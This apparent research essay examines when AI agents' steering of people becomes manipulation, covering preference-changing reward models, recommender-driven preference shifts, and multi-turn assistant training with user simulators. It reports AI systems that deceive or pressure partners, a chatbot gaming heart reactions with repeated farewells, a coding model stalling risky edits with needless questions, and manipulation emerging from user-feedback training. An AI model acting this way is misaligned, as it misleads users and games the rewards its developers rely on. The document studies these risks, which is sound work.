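Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change them. The simplest way to measure it is to ask people whether the system was trying to change them, but they may be wrong, and the question itself may prompt them to say yes. They can also miss real changes in themselves. For example, people who used the teaching robot arm gave better commands but did not report understanding the arm significantly better.

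Carroll and colleagues suggest measuring how well people understand the system, for example by asking them to predict what it will do. Knowing that it is an AI is not enough. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, argues that people can form close and harmful attachments to chatbots they know are artificial, and reports growing evidence that labelling a system as AI can deepen their trust in it.

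Outside observers can miss manipulation too. In *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions*, Pi, Becker and Bettison (2025) told some AI assistants to lead simulated users toward bad decisions, then asked language models to identify the malicious assistants. The models almost never accused a harmless assistant, but they missed 73% of the malicious ones when they had to answer yes or no. When they instead rated manipulation from 0 to 10, and a low score was enough to flag an assistant, they missed 20%.

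Carroll and colleagues consider measuring harm with a definition by Jonathan Richens and co-authors, in which an action harms someone if they would have been better off overall without it. This is similar to measuring the partner's loss against the default course of events, and it has the same problem of choosing a baseline. A person's state before the interaction is a poor baseline because people also change for ordinary reasons, often for the better.

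If the definition of manipulation includes harm, it has the odd result that the same moves can be manipulation in a short game but not in a long one. Suppose the partner gets 1 point a round under convention A and 1.2 under convention B, but gets nothing during the three rounds the agent takes to move it from A to B. The partner then has 8.4 points instead of 10 after ten rounds, but 20.4 instead of 20 after twenty. It makes more sense to judge manipulation by how the agent exerted its influence, and to count the harm separately.

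### Five cases

Five examples of steering show how far the accounts disagree. The first two come from the Overcooked experiments. In one, the agent put a plate within its partner's reach, and in the other, it stood in front of the onions until its partner turned to tomatoes. In the third example, a car merges so that the driver behind has to brake. The fourth is the robot with a bonus for keeping people unsure of its aims. The fifth is the trustee MAX, which repaid investors generously until they trusted it and then kept their money.

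| | Bypasses reasoning | Trickery | Pressure | Hidden influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Plate within reach** | Only if the partner takes it without thinking | No | No | Possibly |
| **Blocked onions** | No | No | Yes | Only the purpose |
| **Merging car** | No | Only if it is bluffing | Amounts to coercion | No |
| **Unpredictable robot** | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Trust, then exploitation** | No | Yes | No | Yes |

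Under the bypassing account, almost none of these tactics count as manipulation, because each depends on a person noticing what is going on and responding sensibly. Even MAX's investors reasoned from its record of repayments. MAX and the unpredictable robot would count under the weaker version of the account, which only requires that manipulation interfere with reasoning.

Placing the plate is like putting healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria. Defenders of such arrangements point out that something has to go at eye level, just as a plate has to go somewhere, but this doesn't justify every deliberate choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man on a crowded train who pushes a rival out of the door to make him late for a job interview. Passengers can't avoid bumping into each other, but that doesn't excuse the push. A better defence of placing the plate is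 that it gave the partner a true belief, that a plate was available, and left every other option open.

Noggle would probably not call either kitchen tactic manipulation. He sets aside cases where someone changes the target's circumstances instead of their mind, and likens the two to herding cattle and riding a horse. But changing someone's surroundings can still be manipulation. Iago, the model of a manipulator, does this when he plants a handkerchief to make Othello suspicious. The handkerchief makes Othello believe something false, whereas a cook who sees the agent in front of the onions correctly believes that the way is blocked.

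But neither cook knew that some soups earned double, and Noggle counts deliberately omitting relevant information as manipulation. One of his examples is a charity that does not mention how much of each donation goes on salaries. The agent in the kitchen could not speak, and the researchers chose not to tell its partners about the bonus, so if anyone tricked the cooks, the researchers did. An assistant that can talk to its user could not excuse an omission by saying it was unable to speak.

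The merging car gives the driver a choice between braking and a collision. Only braking is acceptable, so this is closer to coercion than to manipulation. The driver understands the situation and may resent it. But if the car would actually get out of the way, the driver brakes because of a false belief, and the car has tricked them.

The unpredictable robot is manipulative on three of the accounts. Its reward includes a penalty for collisions, so it is trying to avoid them. A person who thinks this is only 50% likely is further from the truth than one who is sure of it, and the bonus rewards the robot for that gap. The uncertainty also pressures people, since even a small chance of a collision is a good reason to give way. The robot would lose much of its influence over anyone who worked out its aims.

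MAX's early repayments led people to expect more repayments. Pi and colleagues saw a similar pattern in conversation. Malicious assistants that planned ahead often began by agreeing with the user's goal, then stressed its risks and gradually introduced another choice. With planning and an extra exchange, simulated users accepted the assistant's recommendation in 36% of scenarios, compared with 15% without the extra exchange. These users were language models playing characters, so the figures are weak evidence of how often people would give in.

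Building trust is not manipulative in itself, because a trustworthy partner does it too. The trustee FAIR also built trust early, to equalise final earnings. If its first repayments led people to expect more than it later gave them, FAIR tricked them as well, though for a better purpose.

All five agents gained from changing what the other party did, so incentive does not separate the cases. The agents in the plate and onion cases raised the team's score, while the car and MAX left people worse off. The accounts agree most about the unpredictable robot and MAX, which both depend on people misjudging the agent. Relying on such misjudgment seems the clearest sign that steering has become manipulation. Blocking the onions and cutting off a driver can also be wrong, but the reason is that they restrict what people can do.

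### Can an agent manipulate an artificial partner?

Many of the partners in these experiments were programs. Franklin and colleagues quote a definition of AI manipulation that covers covert attempts to change "a human (or other agent)", so it can apply to programs. The philosophical accounts differ on whether steering a program counts as manipulation.

An agent can be tricked only if it has something that can be true or false, or at least accurate or inaccurate. A mean-based learner does, because it keeps a running total for each action and uses the best total to choose its next action. An agent that plays Top for 500 rounds and then switches to Bottom exploits the learner's outdated totals. Language models provide a clearer example. One of the models trained by Piche and colleagues claimed that scissors beat rock, and a larger model accepted the claim. This is ordinary deception if we count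 what a model accepts as a belief.

Pressure can work on any system that responds to incentives, including a naive learner facing an extortioner. But in Noggle's later account, pressure is manipulative only if the target acts against its own better judgement. A naive learner has no judgement apart from its estimates of reward, so an extortioner can exploit it without manipulating it.

The other two accounts are harder to apply to programs. Gorin describes rational capacities as the abilities to revise beliefs logically, weigh options against one's values and act on the result. A language model does some of this, but a table of action values does very little. If hidden influence means influence outside conscious awareness, then either all influence on a program without consciousness is hidden or the idea doesn't apply.

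Whether it would be wrong to manipulate a program is a separate question. If the program has no interests or autonomy, the harm falls on whoever relies on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man who pretends to be suicidal in front of a police officer. The officer takes him to a psychiatrist, who isn't fooled but has to admit him under the hospital's rules. The man deceives the officer to manoeuvre the psychiatrist. An agent that tricks somebody's negotiating program manoeuvres the program's owner in much the same way.

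### Whether benefit excuses steering

If manipulation were wrong only because it harmed people, nobody could object to manipulating them for their own good. The case for such manipulation is strongest when the target already wants the result. Gorin mentions a doctor who slants information so that a severely depressed patient can make the decision she herself thinks best. The slant compensates for her illness. In the kitchen, likewise, the cooks presumably wanted to score well, and blocking the onions helped them.

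The objection from autonomy is that even when manipulation helps people, the decision was still theirs to make. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Massimo Renzo argues that a manipulator who helps people reach their own goals still decides for them whether and how to pursue those goals. Sarah Buss replies that manipulation leaves people able to choose, and that they may welcome some of it, for instance in courtship. But a person with a false belief may choose freely and still fail to get what they want. Buss's reply is more convincing for the plate, which the cook could ignore, than for the robot that hides its aims.

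Philosophers also disagree about whether manipulation is always wrong. Some hold that it is always wrong to some extent but that other considerations can outweigh this, as when an interrogator manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. Others think it is not wrong at all in some settings. Players expect feints in a game, so an air-hockey robot does not wrong its opponent by luring them into shooting left. Sophie Gibert goes further and argues that manipulation is wrong only when it violates some other right.

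If manipulation is always wrong to some extent, its benefits can justify it only when no open method would work. Nobody had tried telling the cooks about the double points, so the benefit does not justify steering them silently, at least outside an experiment. Silent steering is easier to justify when people have tried to follow the advice and could not, or when there is no time to explain.

Consent can remove the objection to steering, rather than just outweigh it. Carroll and colleagues note that someone could ask a recommender system to influence them to learn more mathematics. People can consent even to influence they won't notice, by agreeing to a method in advance without knowing when the agent will use it. For example, a person learning to operate a robot arm could agree to let it sometimes exaggerate its lag, even if they won't be able to tell which movements it has altered.

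Such consent covers only what the person understood. Someone who agrees to an exaggerated lag has not agreed to let the robot choose the tray. The person must also be able to change their mind, and the agent must not have steered them into agreeing, because medical ethicists widely hold that manipulated consent is invalid. MAX could easily have obtained an investor's permission after a few generous rounds. Krook makes the related point that people may come to depend emotionally on chatbots, which can then exploit that dependence.

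Another possibility, suggested by Carroll and colleagues, is that platforms could ask users how they want to be influenced and, after a change has happened, whether they approve of it. Refusing to approve would be good evidence that something had gone wrong. Approval is weaker evidence, because the agent has already changed the person who gives it.

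## Steering that changes what the partner wants

When the partner in the two-convention example moves from A to B, it still wants points, and it plays B because B now earns it more. We can measure its gain or loss against the default course because the same payoffs apply with and without steering. If steering also changes what the partner values, the comparison can give opposite answers depending on whether we use its old values or its new ones.

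In the version where a round of B is worth 0.5 to the partner, steering leaves it with 3.5 points over ten rounds instead of 10 points. Suppose that playing B also changes the partner's values, so that it comes to value a round of B at 2 and a round of A at 0.5. The partner has lost 6.5 points by its old values but gained 9 by its new ones, because its seven rounds of B are now worth 14 and ten rounds of A would have been worth only 5. If we ask the partner afterwards, it will judge by its new values and approve of the steering.

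A cook who avoids onions because the agent is in the way has changed strategy but not preferences, unlike one who has come to dislike onions. Sagheb and colleagues treat a person's reward function as one kind of latent strategy. That works for predicting what the person will do next, but to judge whether the person is better off, we need to distinguish preferences from strategy.

### A decision process with changing rewards

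Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model the problem with a Dynamic Reward Markov decision process. This is a Markov decision process with an added set Θ of "cognitive states" that the person can be in. Each cognitive state θ has its own reward function R_θ(s, a, s′), which scores the step from state s to state s′ by action a. A transition rule,

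T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ),

gives the probability of the next state and the next cognitive state together. The agent's action can therefore change θ, just as LILI's actions can change its partner's latent strategy. The difference is that θ also determines how the person scores the result.

A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it earns the highest expected total score when R_θ scores every step, including steps where the person is in some other cognitive state. If no policy is optimal with respect to every θ the person could reach, the process is "normatively ambiguous", and the designer has to decide which cognitive states' scores count.

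In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing turns him back. In his natural state, Bob gives each step without conspiracy theories a score of 10 and each step with them −100. As a conspiracy theorist, he scores them −100 and 100. The totals over three steps depend on which of Bob's preferences we use:

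| Preferences that count | Never show them | Always show them |
|---|---|---|
| **Initial** | 30 | −300 |
| **At each moment** | 30 | 100 |
| **Final** | 30 | 300 |
| **Without the system** | 30 | −300 |

Carroll and colleagues then apply the numbers in the table to a different case. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She does not want nudges while she is tired, but once she is energised she wants them, even for times when she will be tired again. A rule based only on these numbers must either nudge Diana and turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, or do neither. Many people would want to protect Bob and nudge Diana, although nudging her against her present wishes may be paternalistic.

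One reply is that the model leaves out the difference between the two cases. Bob's new preferences seem to depend on false beliefs, which can be checked against the facts, as with the people who misjudged how a robot arm would move. Carroll and colleagues agree that a change of belief alone should not generally count as a change in the reward function. A designer could score each step by what the person would think if their beliefs were correct. But current methods learn preferences from people's choices and ratings, which also reflect mood, appetite and mistakes. Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone can fully separate these influences.

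### Whose preferences count

An agent scored by a person's initial preferences cannot raise its score by changing what the person wants, but it can lock them into preferences they would have outgrown. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot trained on the preferences of a user who at first endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot may keep encouraging those patterns even if the user would have come to question them.

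Judging an agent by a person's initial preferences can also reward it for changing that person. In an example adapted from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He will pursue poetry only if his AI assistant motivates him. The assistant should, by his initial preferences, push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he will come to hate it and score every further step at −10.

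Current preferences can differ from initial ones when people change their minds. For example, Alice might ask her assistant to refuse future requests for unhealthy food, then later ask it to ignore that and order fast food. The assistant should refuse if it follows her initial preferences, but place the order if it follows her current ones. Following her current preferences lets her change her mind but prevents her from binding herself in advance.

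An agent that always plans by the person's current preferences has no direct reason to change them, but it may still do so as a side effect. For example, it would push Derek into poetry and stop once he hated it. Planning only one step ahead does not solve the problem either, because a news site that does this will choose clickbait, which gets more clicks at first but later leaves readers disillusioned. Following current preferences can also prevent helpful change, since a trainer that does so will leave Diana on the couch.

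Another option is to score each step by the preferences the person has at that moment. Recommender systems trained on long-term clicks do something close to this, because each click reflects what the user wants at the time. This standard allows helpful change, but it also rewards the agent for giving people preferences that are easier to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues prove a version of this for cases where there are two possible reward functions and the change from one to the other is permanent. If the person can average a higher reward per step after the change than without it, every optimal policy over a long enough horizon causes the change.

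A stronger objection from Bob would only delay the result. If he scored the first conspiracy theory at −1,000 instead of −100, showing him conspiracy theories would still earn more over thirteen or more steps. Adding his scores together also assumes that a point means the same to Bob before and after the change. Adding the agent's points to the partner's raises the same difficulty.

Adding θ to the state and writing a single reward function that depends on it does not help. Carroll and colleagues point out that this either amounts to scoring each step by the preferences held at that moment or leaves open which preferences to use.

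The argument for using final preferences is that people often judge better in hindsight. By this standard, Diana would get her exercise. But the standard ignores every objection the person had before the change, so it gives the agent the most freedom to influence them. It makes showing Bob conspiracy theories the better policy even over a single step.

The last candidate is to judge the agent by the preferences the person would have had without the system. This lets people develop in their own way, but the agent gets no credit for helping them develop further. Diana would have stayed tired without the trainer, so the trainer leaves her alone. This standard can still reward influence. Derek would have kept his ambition without the assistant, and judged by that ambition, it is better to push him into poetry. A stricter version allows only policies under which people's preferences develop exactly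 as they would have without the system. In most of the paper's examples, the only policy it allows is doing nothing.

The choice of standard can even change which task an agent has a reason to block. In Carroll and colleagues' version of Overcooked, the human cook gets a small extra reward of θ for each onion they put in a pot and 1 − θ for each soup they deliver on a plate. The cook comes to like a job more by doing it, as each onion moves θ halfway to 1 and each delivery halves it. A cook who starts at θ = 0 cares only about deliveries but reaches 7/8 after three onions. Each soup needs three onions but only one plate, so a cook who loves handling onions can get up to 3 points of this reward per soup, while one who loves delivering gets 1. An agent that goes by the cook's preferences at each moment, or by their final ones, therefore has a reason to block the plates until the cook learns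 to like handling onions. An agent that goes by the cook's initial preferences has a reason to block the onions so that the cook never learns to like handling them.

Carroll and colleagues also propose giving every possible version of the person a veto. A policy is "unambiguously desirable" if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing) for every θ in Θ,

where EU_θ(π) is the expected total reward of policy π as scored by R_θ. The agent then chooses a policy from this set that no other policy in the set could improve on for one θ without making things worse for another. This protects Bob, but tired Diana vetoes the nudge. In all, Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either risks harmful influence or is too cautious to be practical.

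### How the new preference came about

Two ideas from philosophy help explain why neither the earlier nor the later preferences can settle the matter. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster discusses adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting their wants to what they can get. The fox in the fable cannot reach the grapes and decides they are sour. His contentment without them is poor evidence that he is better off. The same applies to the cook who learned to love onions because the agent was blocking the plates. We therefore have reason to distrust later approval when the agent has restricted the person's options.

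L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) gives a reason to doubt the earlier preferences too. Some experiences, such as having a child, change what people care about, and people cannot know in advance what those experiences are like. Paul's best-known example is the choice to become a vampire. In the example, every vampire is glad to have become one, but someone still deciding can't tell whether that gladness is good evidence for the choice or just an effect of the change. She suggests that people facing such choices should ask whether they want to discover what the new life would be like. An agent that makes the change on someone's behalf takes that choice away from them.

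In both cases it matters how the new preference came about. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) applies this idea to changes in people's judgements about who should receive a donated kidney. If later answers reflect better-formed preferences, an AI system should follow them. If people have stopped considering all the information, there is a case for using the judgements they made when they did. If the answers remain unsettled, the system could point out the inconsistencies or keep presenting cases until the answers settle.

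This approach is harder to use when the system has helped cause the change. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people construct preferences through interaction as well as revealing them. We therefore cannot tell from satisfied preferences whether a system respected someone's agency or got them to want what it offered. One remedy is to let people score the change itself. The 2024 model can express such scores only indirectly, and Carroll and colleagues suggest adding reward functions that evaluate the move from one θ to another. Diana might then approve in advance of being nudged when tired, and Bob could refuse to be turned into a conspiracy theorist. Alice's case would still be a problem, because she may also change her mind about which changes she approves of.

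### Estimating preference shifts in advance

To compare people's preferences under a system with those they would have had without it, a designer has to estimate both. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to do this before deployment, using only records of what earlier recommenders showed people and what those people chose.

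They trained a neural network to predict a user's next preferences from that history. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so they used an assumed rule for how preferences lead to choices and trained the network to make the recorded choices likely. To test a new recommender, they let it offer items to the model, drew a simulated choice, added it to the history and repeated. They also did this with a recommender that offered items at random, to approximate having no recommender, and called the resulting changes "natural preference shifts".

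The test used simulated users so the researchers could check the estimates against the true preferences. Each user's tastes were an angle on a circle, starting near 130 degrees. At each step, users moved toward tastes they expected the recommender to satisfy, while giving some weight to their present ones. Users with certain tastes also chose less randomly, which made them easier to keep engaged. The network learned from 7,500 histories of ten steps each. It predicted preferences about as well as a method given the true rules, and the preference shifts it simulated under the random recommender were close to the real ones.

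The researchers then compared a myopic recommender with one trained for long-term engagement. Both changed people's tastes, but the long-term one moved them much further and concentrated them in one region. The table shows how well each recommender's items matched different sets of preferences, using the true rules:

| Preferences used to score the items | Myopic | Long-term |
|---|---|---|
| **At each moment** | 5.71 | 7.49 |
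| **Initial** | 1.99 | −0.08 |
| **With random recommendations** | 2.01 | −1.09 |

The long-term recommender does better when judged by users' preferences at each moment and worse by the other two standards. Carroll and colleagues measure the shift as the difference between the score under users' actual preferences and the score under a baseline. With random recommendations as the baseline, the shift is 3.70 for the myopic recommender and 8.58 for the long-term one. Adding the two baseline scores to the training objective kept the long-term recommender much closer to both baselines but somewhat reduced engagement.

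The experiment does not show that real recommenders do this. The researchers designed the simulation so that changing people's tastes would improve the recommender's results, and real preferences may depend on beliefs and long-term aims that the simulation leaves out. The baseline is also debatable, because someone who sees random items is still reacting to what a system shows them.

The learned model was also least accurate for the ordinary long-term recommender, the case where designers would most need accuracy. It correctly ranked this recommender below the one with the modified objective. But it estimated the ordinary recommender's score under the random baseline as 2.05, when the true figure was −1.09, and the shift as about 3.5, when it was 8.6. A designer relying on the shift estimate would have concluded that the long-term recommender changed people about as much as the myopic one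 actually did.

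## Why training on whole conversations can reward steering the user

An AI assistant talking with a person faces much the same problem as a robot with an unfamiliar partner. The user's beliefs, desires and feelings correspond to the partner's latent strategy z. The assistant sees only the user's messages, and each of its replies can change the z that shapes the user's next message.

Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, describe users in almost the same form as LILI's latent dynamics. They train a language model to play the user. After each reply from the assistant, it first generates a private state and then a message:

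zₜ₊₁ ~ P( · | cₜ), then uₜ₊₁ ~ P( · | zₜ₊₁, cₜ).

Here cₜ is the conversation up to the assistant's latest reply, and u is the user's next message. The state z includes the user's unspoken thoughts and a rating of the reply from 1 to 5. Naous and colleagues use these ratings as the reward for training an assistant. This works about as well as having a separate model judge the replies and takes less than half the computation.

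LILI's air-hockey robot was rewarded mainly for blocking the puck, and it changed its opponent's behavior to help it do that. Here the assistant's reward is the user's rating, which is part of the user's own state. That rating can go up because the replies have improved or because the user has become easier to please, and the assistant is rewarded either way.

### Scoring replies and scoring conversations

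Developers have usually trained assistants by scoring one reply at a time. The assistant learns to

maximise E[ R(mⱼ | hⱼ) ] for each reply separately,

where mⱼ is the assistant's j-th reply and hⱼ is the conversation before it, including the user's latest message. This objective is myopic, because the assistant earns nothing from the effect of its reply on what the user does next.

A multi-turn objective scores the whole conversation or its later result:

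maximise E[ R*(u₁, m₁, …, u_K, m_K | g) ],

where K is the number of turns and g is the user's goal. Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, use an objective of this kind and spell out where each message comes from:

mⱼ ~ π( · | hⱼ), uⱼ₊₁ ~ U( · | hⱼ, mⱼ).

The assistant's policy π produces the reply mⱼ, and U produces the user's next message. In training, U is usually a user simulator, a language model that plays the user, because conversations with real people are slow and expensive to collect. Since U depends on mⱼ, an early reply can earn credit for what the user does several turns later.

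Suppose someone asks for an essay on climate change without mentioning that it is for ten-year-olds. As a single reply, a full draft scores 0.7 and a question about the readers scores 0.3, so an assistant trained on single replies writes the draft. If the user then has to correct the draft three times, the whole conversation might score 0.5, compared with 0.8 if the assistant had asked first. Training on whole conversations therefore rewards asking. But if conversations in which the assistant persuaded the user that the original draft suits children scored 0.9, the same training would reward persuasion instead.

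A reward for single replies can also indirectly target users' later behaviour. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a version of Meta's chatbot partly to attract "Love Reactions", heart emojis that users can attach to a reply. They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them were more likely to come back. When the share of replies with hearts on someone's first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that they were still active in the second week were 8% higher. This correlation does not show that earning more hearts makes people return, but a developer who chooses a signal for this reason is aiming to bring users back as well as to improve each reply.

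### CollabLLM: rewarding a reply for what follows

In *CollabLLM* (2025), Wu, Galley and colleagues train assistants to consider where a conversation is going. They score each possible reply by its multiturn-aware reward,

MR(mⱼ) = E[ R*(conversation so far + mⱼ + continuation | g) ].

To estimate it, they let the assistant and a simulated user continue the conversation for up to two more turns, repeat this three times and average the results. The score for each conversation has three parts:

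R* ≈ S(final answer, reference answer) − min(λ · tokens, 1) + R_LLM.

S measures success at the task, for example whether a piece of code passes its tests. The middle term penalises long conversations by counting tokens, the words and word fragments that the user reads or writes. With the λ used for document-writing tasks, 2,000 tokens lower the score by 0.2 points. R_LLM is a rating from 0 to 1 that another language model gives for qualities such as engagement.

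The simulated user is GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that role-plays a person. In the writing task, it receives a finished article as its goal. Its instructions are to make vague requests at first, make occasional mistakes, mention personal preferences and end the chat when satisfied. Training then makes the assistant's high-scoring replies more likely and its low-scoring ones less likely.

In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. The original model writes one immediately, but it also converts everything to lower case and removes common words, which the user didn't ask for. The CollabLLM assistant first asks what the user needs. A judge that scored single replies rated the immediate answer higher because it looked more complete. The multiturn-aware reward was much higher for the clarifying question, because the simulated continuations led to correct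 code.

Wu and colleagues built CollabLLM from Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model, and compared it with the original model and with the same model prompted to ask questions. The table shows the version of CollabLLM that produced their headline figures.

| Measure | Original model | Prompted to ask | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Documents: similarity to the goal article** | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
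| **Code: % passing tests** | 9.3 | 11.0 | 13.0 |
| **Maths: % correct** | 11.0 | 12.5 | 16.5 |
| **Documents: interactivity rating** | 46 | 62 | 92 |

The reported improvement in task performance over the prompted version averages 18.5% in relative terms, but the absolute gains are only about 2 to 4 points. Interactivity improved much more, but the training reward already included a similar rating.

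In another test, 201 people each used the assistants to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement over at least eight turns. CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4% compared with the original model. Ratings of the original model fell during the later turns, while those of CollabLLM rose. One participant praised it for "making you think of things you never thought of". Another complained of having to repeat information. Participants rated their own documents, so the study is a better measure of their satisfaction than of the quality of the writing.

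Some of this improvement is better adaptation, not steering. If a user already knew that the essay was for children, the question only reveals what they wanted. The assistant steers when its question makes someone think of a requirement they had not considered, and so changes what they ask for. The praise for "things you never thought of" suggests that this happened too, and that people can welcome it.

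CollabLLM's training could not reward the assistant for changing the simulated user's goal, because the goal document was fixed. Real users often start with only a rough idea, and a question such as "Should it end on a hopeful note?" may create a preference as well as reveal one. The study with people did not measure how often the assistant's questions did this.

The assistant also learned to ask for clarification too often. After training only on coding, it sought it on 53% of ambiguous reading questions, compared with 16% for the original model. But it answered only 72% of clear reading questions directly, down from 90%.

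### Four premises for a risk of manipulation

The same objective that encourages useful questions can also encourage manipulation. The argument has four premises:

1. The assistant's reward depends on what the user does later.
2. The assistant can change what the user does later.
3. Changing the user is sometimes an easier way to earn reward than helping.
4. Training finds the easier way.

If all four hold, training will sometimes produce an assistant that steers its users instead of helping them. The steering is manipulation if it relies on users misjudging the assistant or their own situation.

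A developer can make the reward depend less on the user by rewarding only verified success. If a program tests the finished code, flattering the user doesn't raise the score. The S term in CollabLLM's reward works this way in the coding task. The other two terms leave more room for steering, since an assistant could shorten the conversation by getting the user to settle for less.

Verification is a strong objection where it is possible, but much of what makes a conversation useful is hard to verify. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026), the best-trained assistant improved most in neutrality, detail and clarity, but did not improve significantly in numerical accuracy or code correctness.

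An automatic check can also measure the wrong thing. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers in τ-bench, a customer-service test that checks whether a database ends in the expected state. They judged 71% of the conversations that failed this check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some participants may have missed real errors, and later audits found faults in the test. Still, a reward based on this check would often not match users' judgments of whether they had been helped.

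An assistant may be able to change what users do even in a short conversation. Suh and colleagues limited their conversations to five exchanges, which covers 91% of those in WildChat, a large collection of real chats with OpenAI's models. Few people will change their values in five exchanges, but the assistant does not need them to if it can earn more reward by affecting what they accept, what they ask for next or how they rate the result.

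Han and colleagues provide evidence that small changes in behaviour are possible. In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version of the chatbot, the version trained hardest to attract hearts received 28% more of them. Its most visible change was a more cheerful tone. About 0.1% of replies receive a heart, so a 28% increase would be about three more per 10,000 replies. The test measured users' reactions and does not show that the chatbot changed what they wanted.

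As assistants become more capable, doing what the user asked should more often earn a higher rating than persuading them to accept something easier. Suppose a user asks for a complicated program and will rate the result 9 if it works and 3 if it doesn't. If the assistant succeeds with probability p, its expected rating is 3 + 6p. It could instead persuade the user to accept a simpler program that works 90% of the time and earns a 7 if it works and a 3 if it doesn't, for an expected rating of 6.6. An assistant that succeeds at the original request 40% of the time expects only 5.4 from attempting it, so it does better to persuade the user. Attempting the original request becomes the better choice once p is above 60%.

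Suggesting the simpler program may be good advice, but the assistant would get the same rating if it had exaggerated the difficulty. Greater capability does not remove the incentive, because a more capable assistant can become more persuasive as well as better at programming. Some requests are also impossible, so even a very capable assistant can earn a good rating on them only by changing what the user expects or believes.

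Companies have already found their models learning easier ways to earn reward. When Han and colleagues put too much weight on hearts from users, the chatbot began repeating farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often give a heart as they end a conversation, so saying goodbye attracts hearts without helping anyone.

*Real time RL for Composer* describes another case, in which Cursor, a company that makes a programming tool, trains its coding model, Composer, on interactions with real users. Part of the reward came from the edits Composer made, and there was no penalty for code it did not write. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. CollabLLM rewards clarifying questions because they help the user, so an observer cannot tell from the question alone whether it serves to help the user or to put off a risky edit.

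The premise that training finds the easier way is the hardest to settle by argument. An agent can have an incentive to steer and still not learn to, as when LILI gave up its detour. Assistants also start from models that already behave acceptably, and developers often penalise large departures from the original model. CollabLLM's training looks only two turns ahead, so it gives the model little incentive to learn a tactic that takes ten turns to work.

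These limits make some kinds of steering less likely, but farewells and unnecessary questions are simple tactics that random variation can produce. Manipulation can be simple too. Williams, Carroll and colleagues found in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) that manipulation emerged within a few rounds of training on feedback from simulated users.

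### What an assistant learns from a simulated user

An assistant trained with a user simulator learns to steer the simulator first, and people may respond differently. In the τ-bench study, Zhou and colleagues compared people with 31 simulators on the same 165 tasks. Only 1% of messages from the GPT-4o simulator were short, compared with 29% of messages from people. The same simulator was polite in 49% of its messages, while people were polite in 15% of theirs. Simulators also tended to volunteer information and rarely complained. The assistant succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people and in up to 77.8% of those with simulators.

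Simulators also rated conversations too highly. GPT-5.1 gave the same conversations higher scores than people did for how human the assistant seemed and for willingness to use it again. An assistant that learns to get high ratings from a simulator may not satisfy people.

To test how this affects training, Suh and colleagues trained otherwise identical assistants with different simulated users. One simulator was a language model instructed to role-play a person, much like CollabLLM's. For another, they trained the same model further on real people's messages from WildChat. Language models scored the conversations from 0 to 100.

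| Simulated user in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with role-play | Trained with the WildChat simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Role-playing model** | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| **WildChat simulator** | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |

The assistant trained with the role-playing simulator gained 20 points with that simulator but only 12 with the other. When 283 people compared replies side by side while writing, this assistant did no better than the untrained one, winning 50.6% of comparisons. The assistant trained with the WildChat simulator won 58.1% against the untrained one. A larger simulator model helped when it was trained on real messages, but not when it was only role-playing.

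This result seems to conflict with CollabLLM's success with people, since CollabLLM also used a role-playing simulator and Suh and colleagues followed its study design. The difference may come from the reward, which was partly tied to a reference answer in CollabLLM, whereas Suh and colleagues relied entirely on language-model judges. It may also come from model size, since their assistant was less than half the size of CollabLLM's. Neither study separates the effects of reward and model size.

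An assistant can get worse at its task while its training reward rises. *LOGIGEN* (2026) calls this "user-simulator hacking". When its assistant trained with a simulator whose replies varied little, reward rose faster and higher, but the assistant's ability declined because it was learning the simulator's quirks. More varied simulators reduced the problem.

Phan and colleagues therefore trained their simulator to imitate 13 difficult habits of real users, such as withholding requirements, changing them midway and not answering clarifying questions. They then tested assistants with nine simulators not used in the training. The assistant trained with their simulator scored an average of 29.5 across eight kinds of task, compared with 26.1 for one trained with GPT-5.5 playing the user.

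The score rose to 31.1 when Phan and colleagues also used the simulated user's private thoughts. After each conversation, a coaching model read these thoughts and wrote advice that guided the assistant's next update. The finished assistant sees only the conversation, but its training drew on private thoughts that no real user provides. They tested their assistants only with simulated users, so we do not know whether these gains carry over to people.

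The simulator can learn shortcuts of its own. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) trained simulators to fool a second model that tries to tell simulated users from real ones. When the second model stayed fixed, the simulators learned to exploit its weaknesses and became easier to distinguish from people. Retraining the second model along with the simulators prevented this.

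Poor transfer offers only limited protection against manipulation. A tactic that depends on one simulator's quirks will probably fail with people, but flattery and false reassurance may work on simulators and people alike. A more realistic simulator should make both useful and manipulative skills transfer better.

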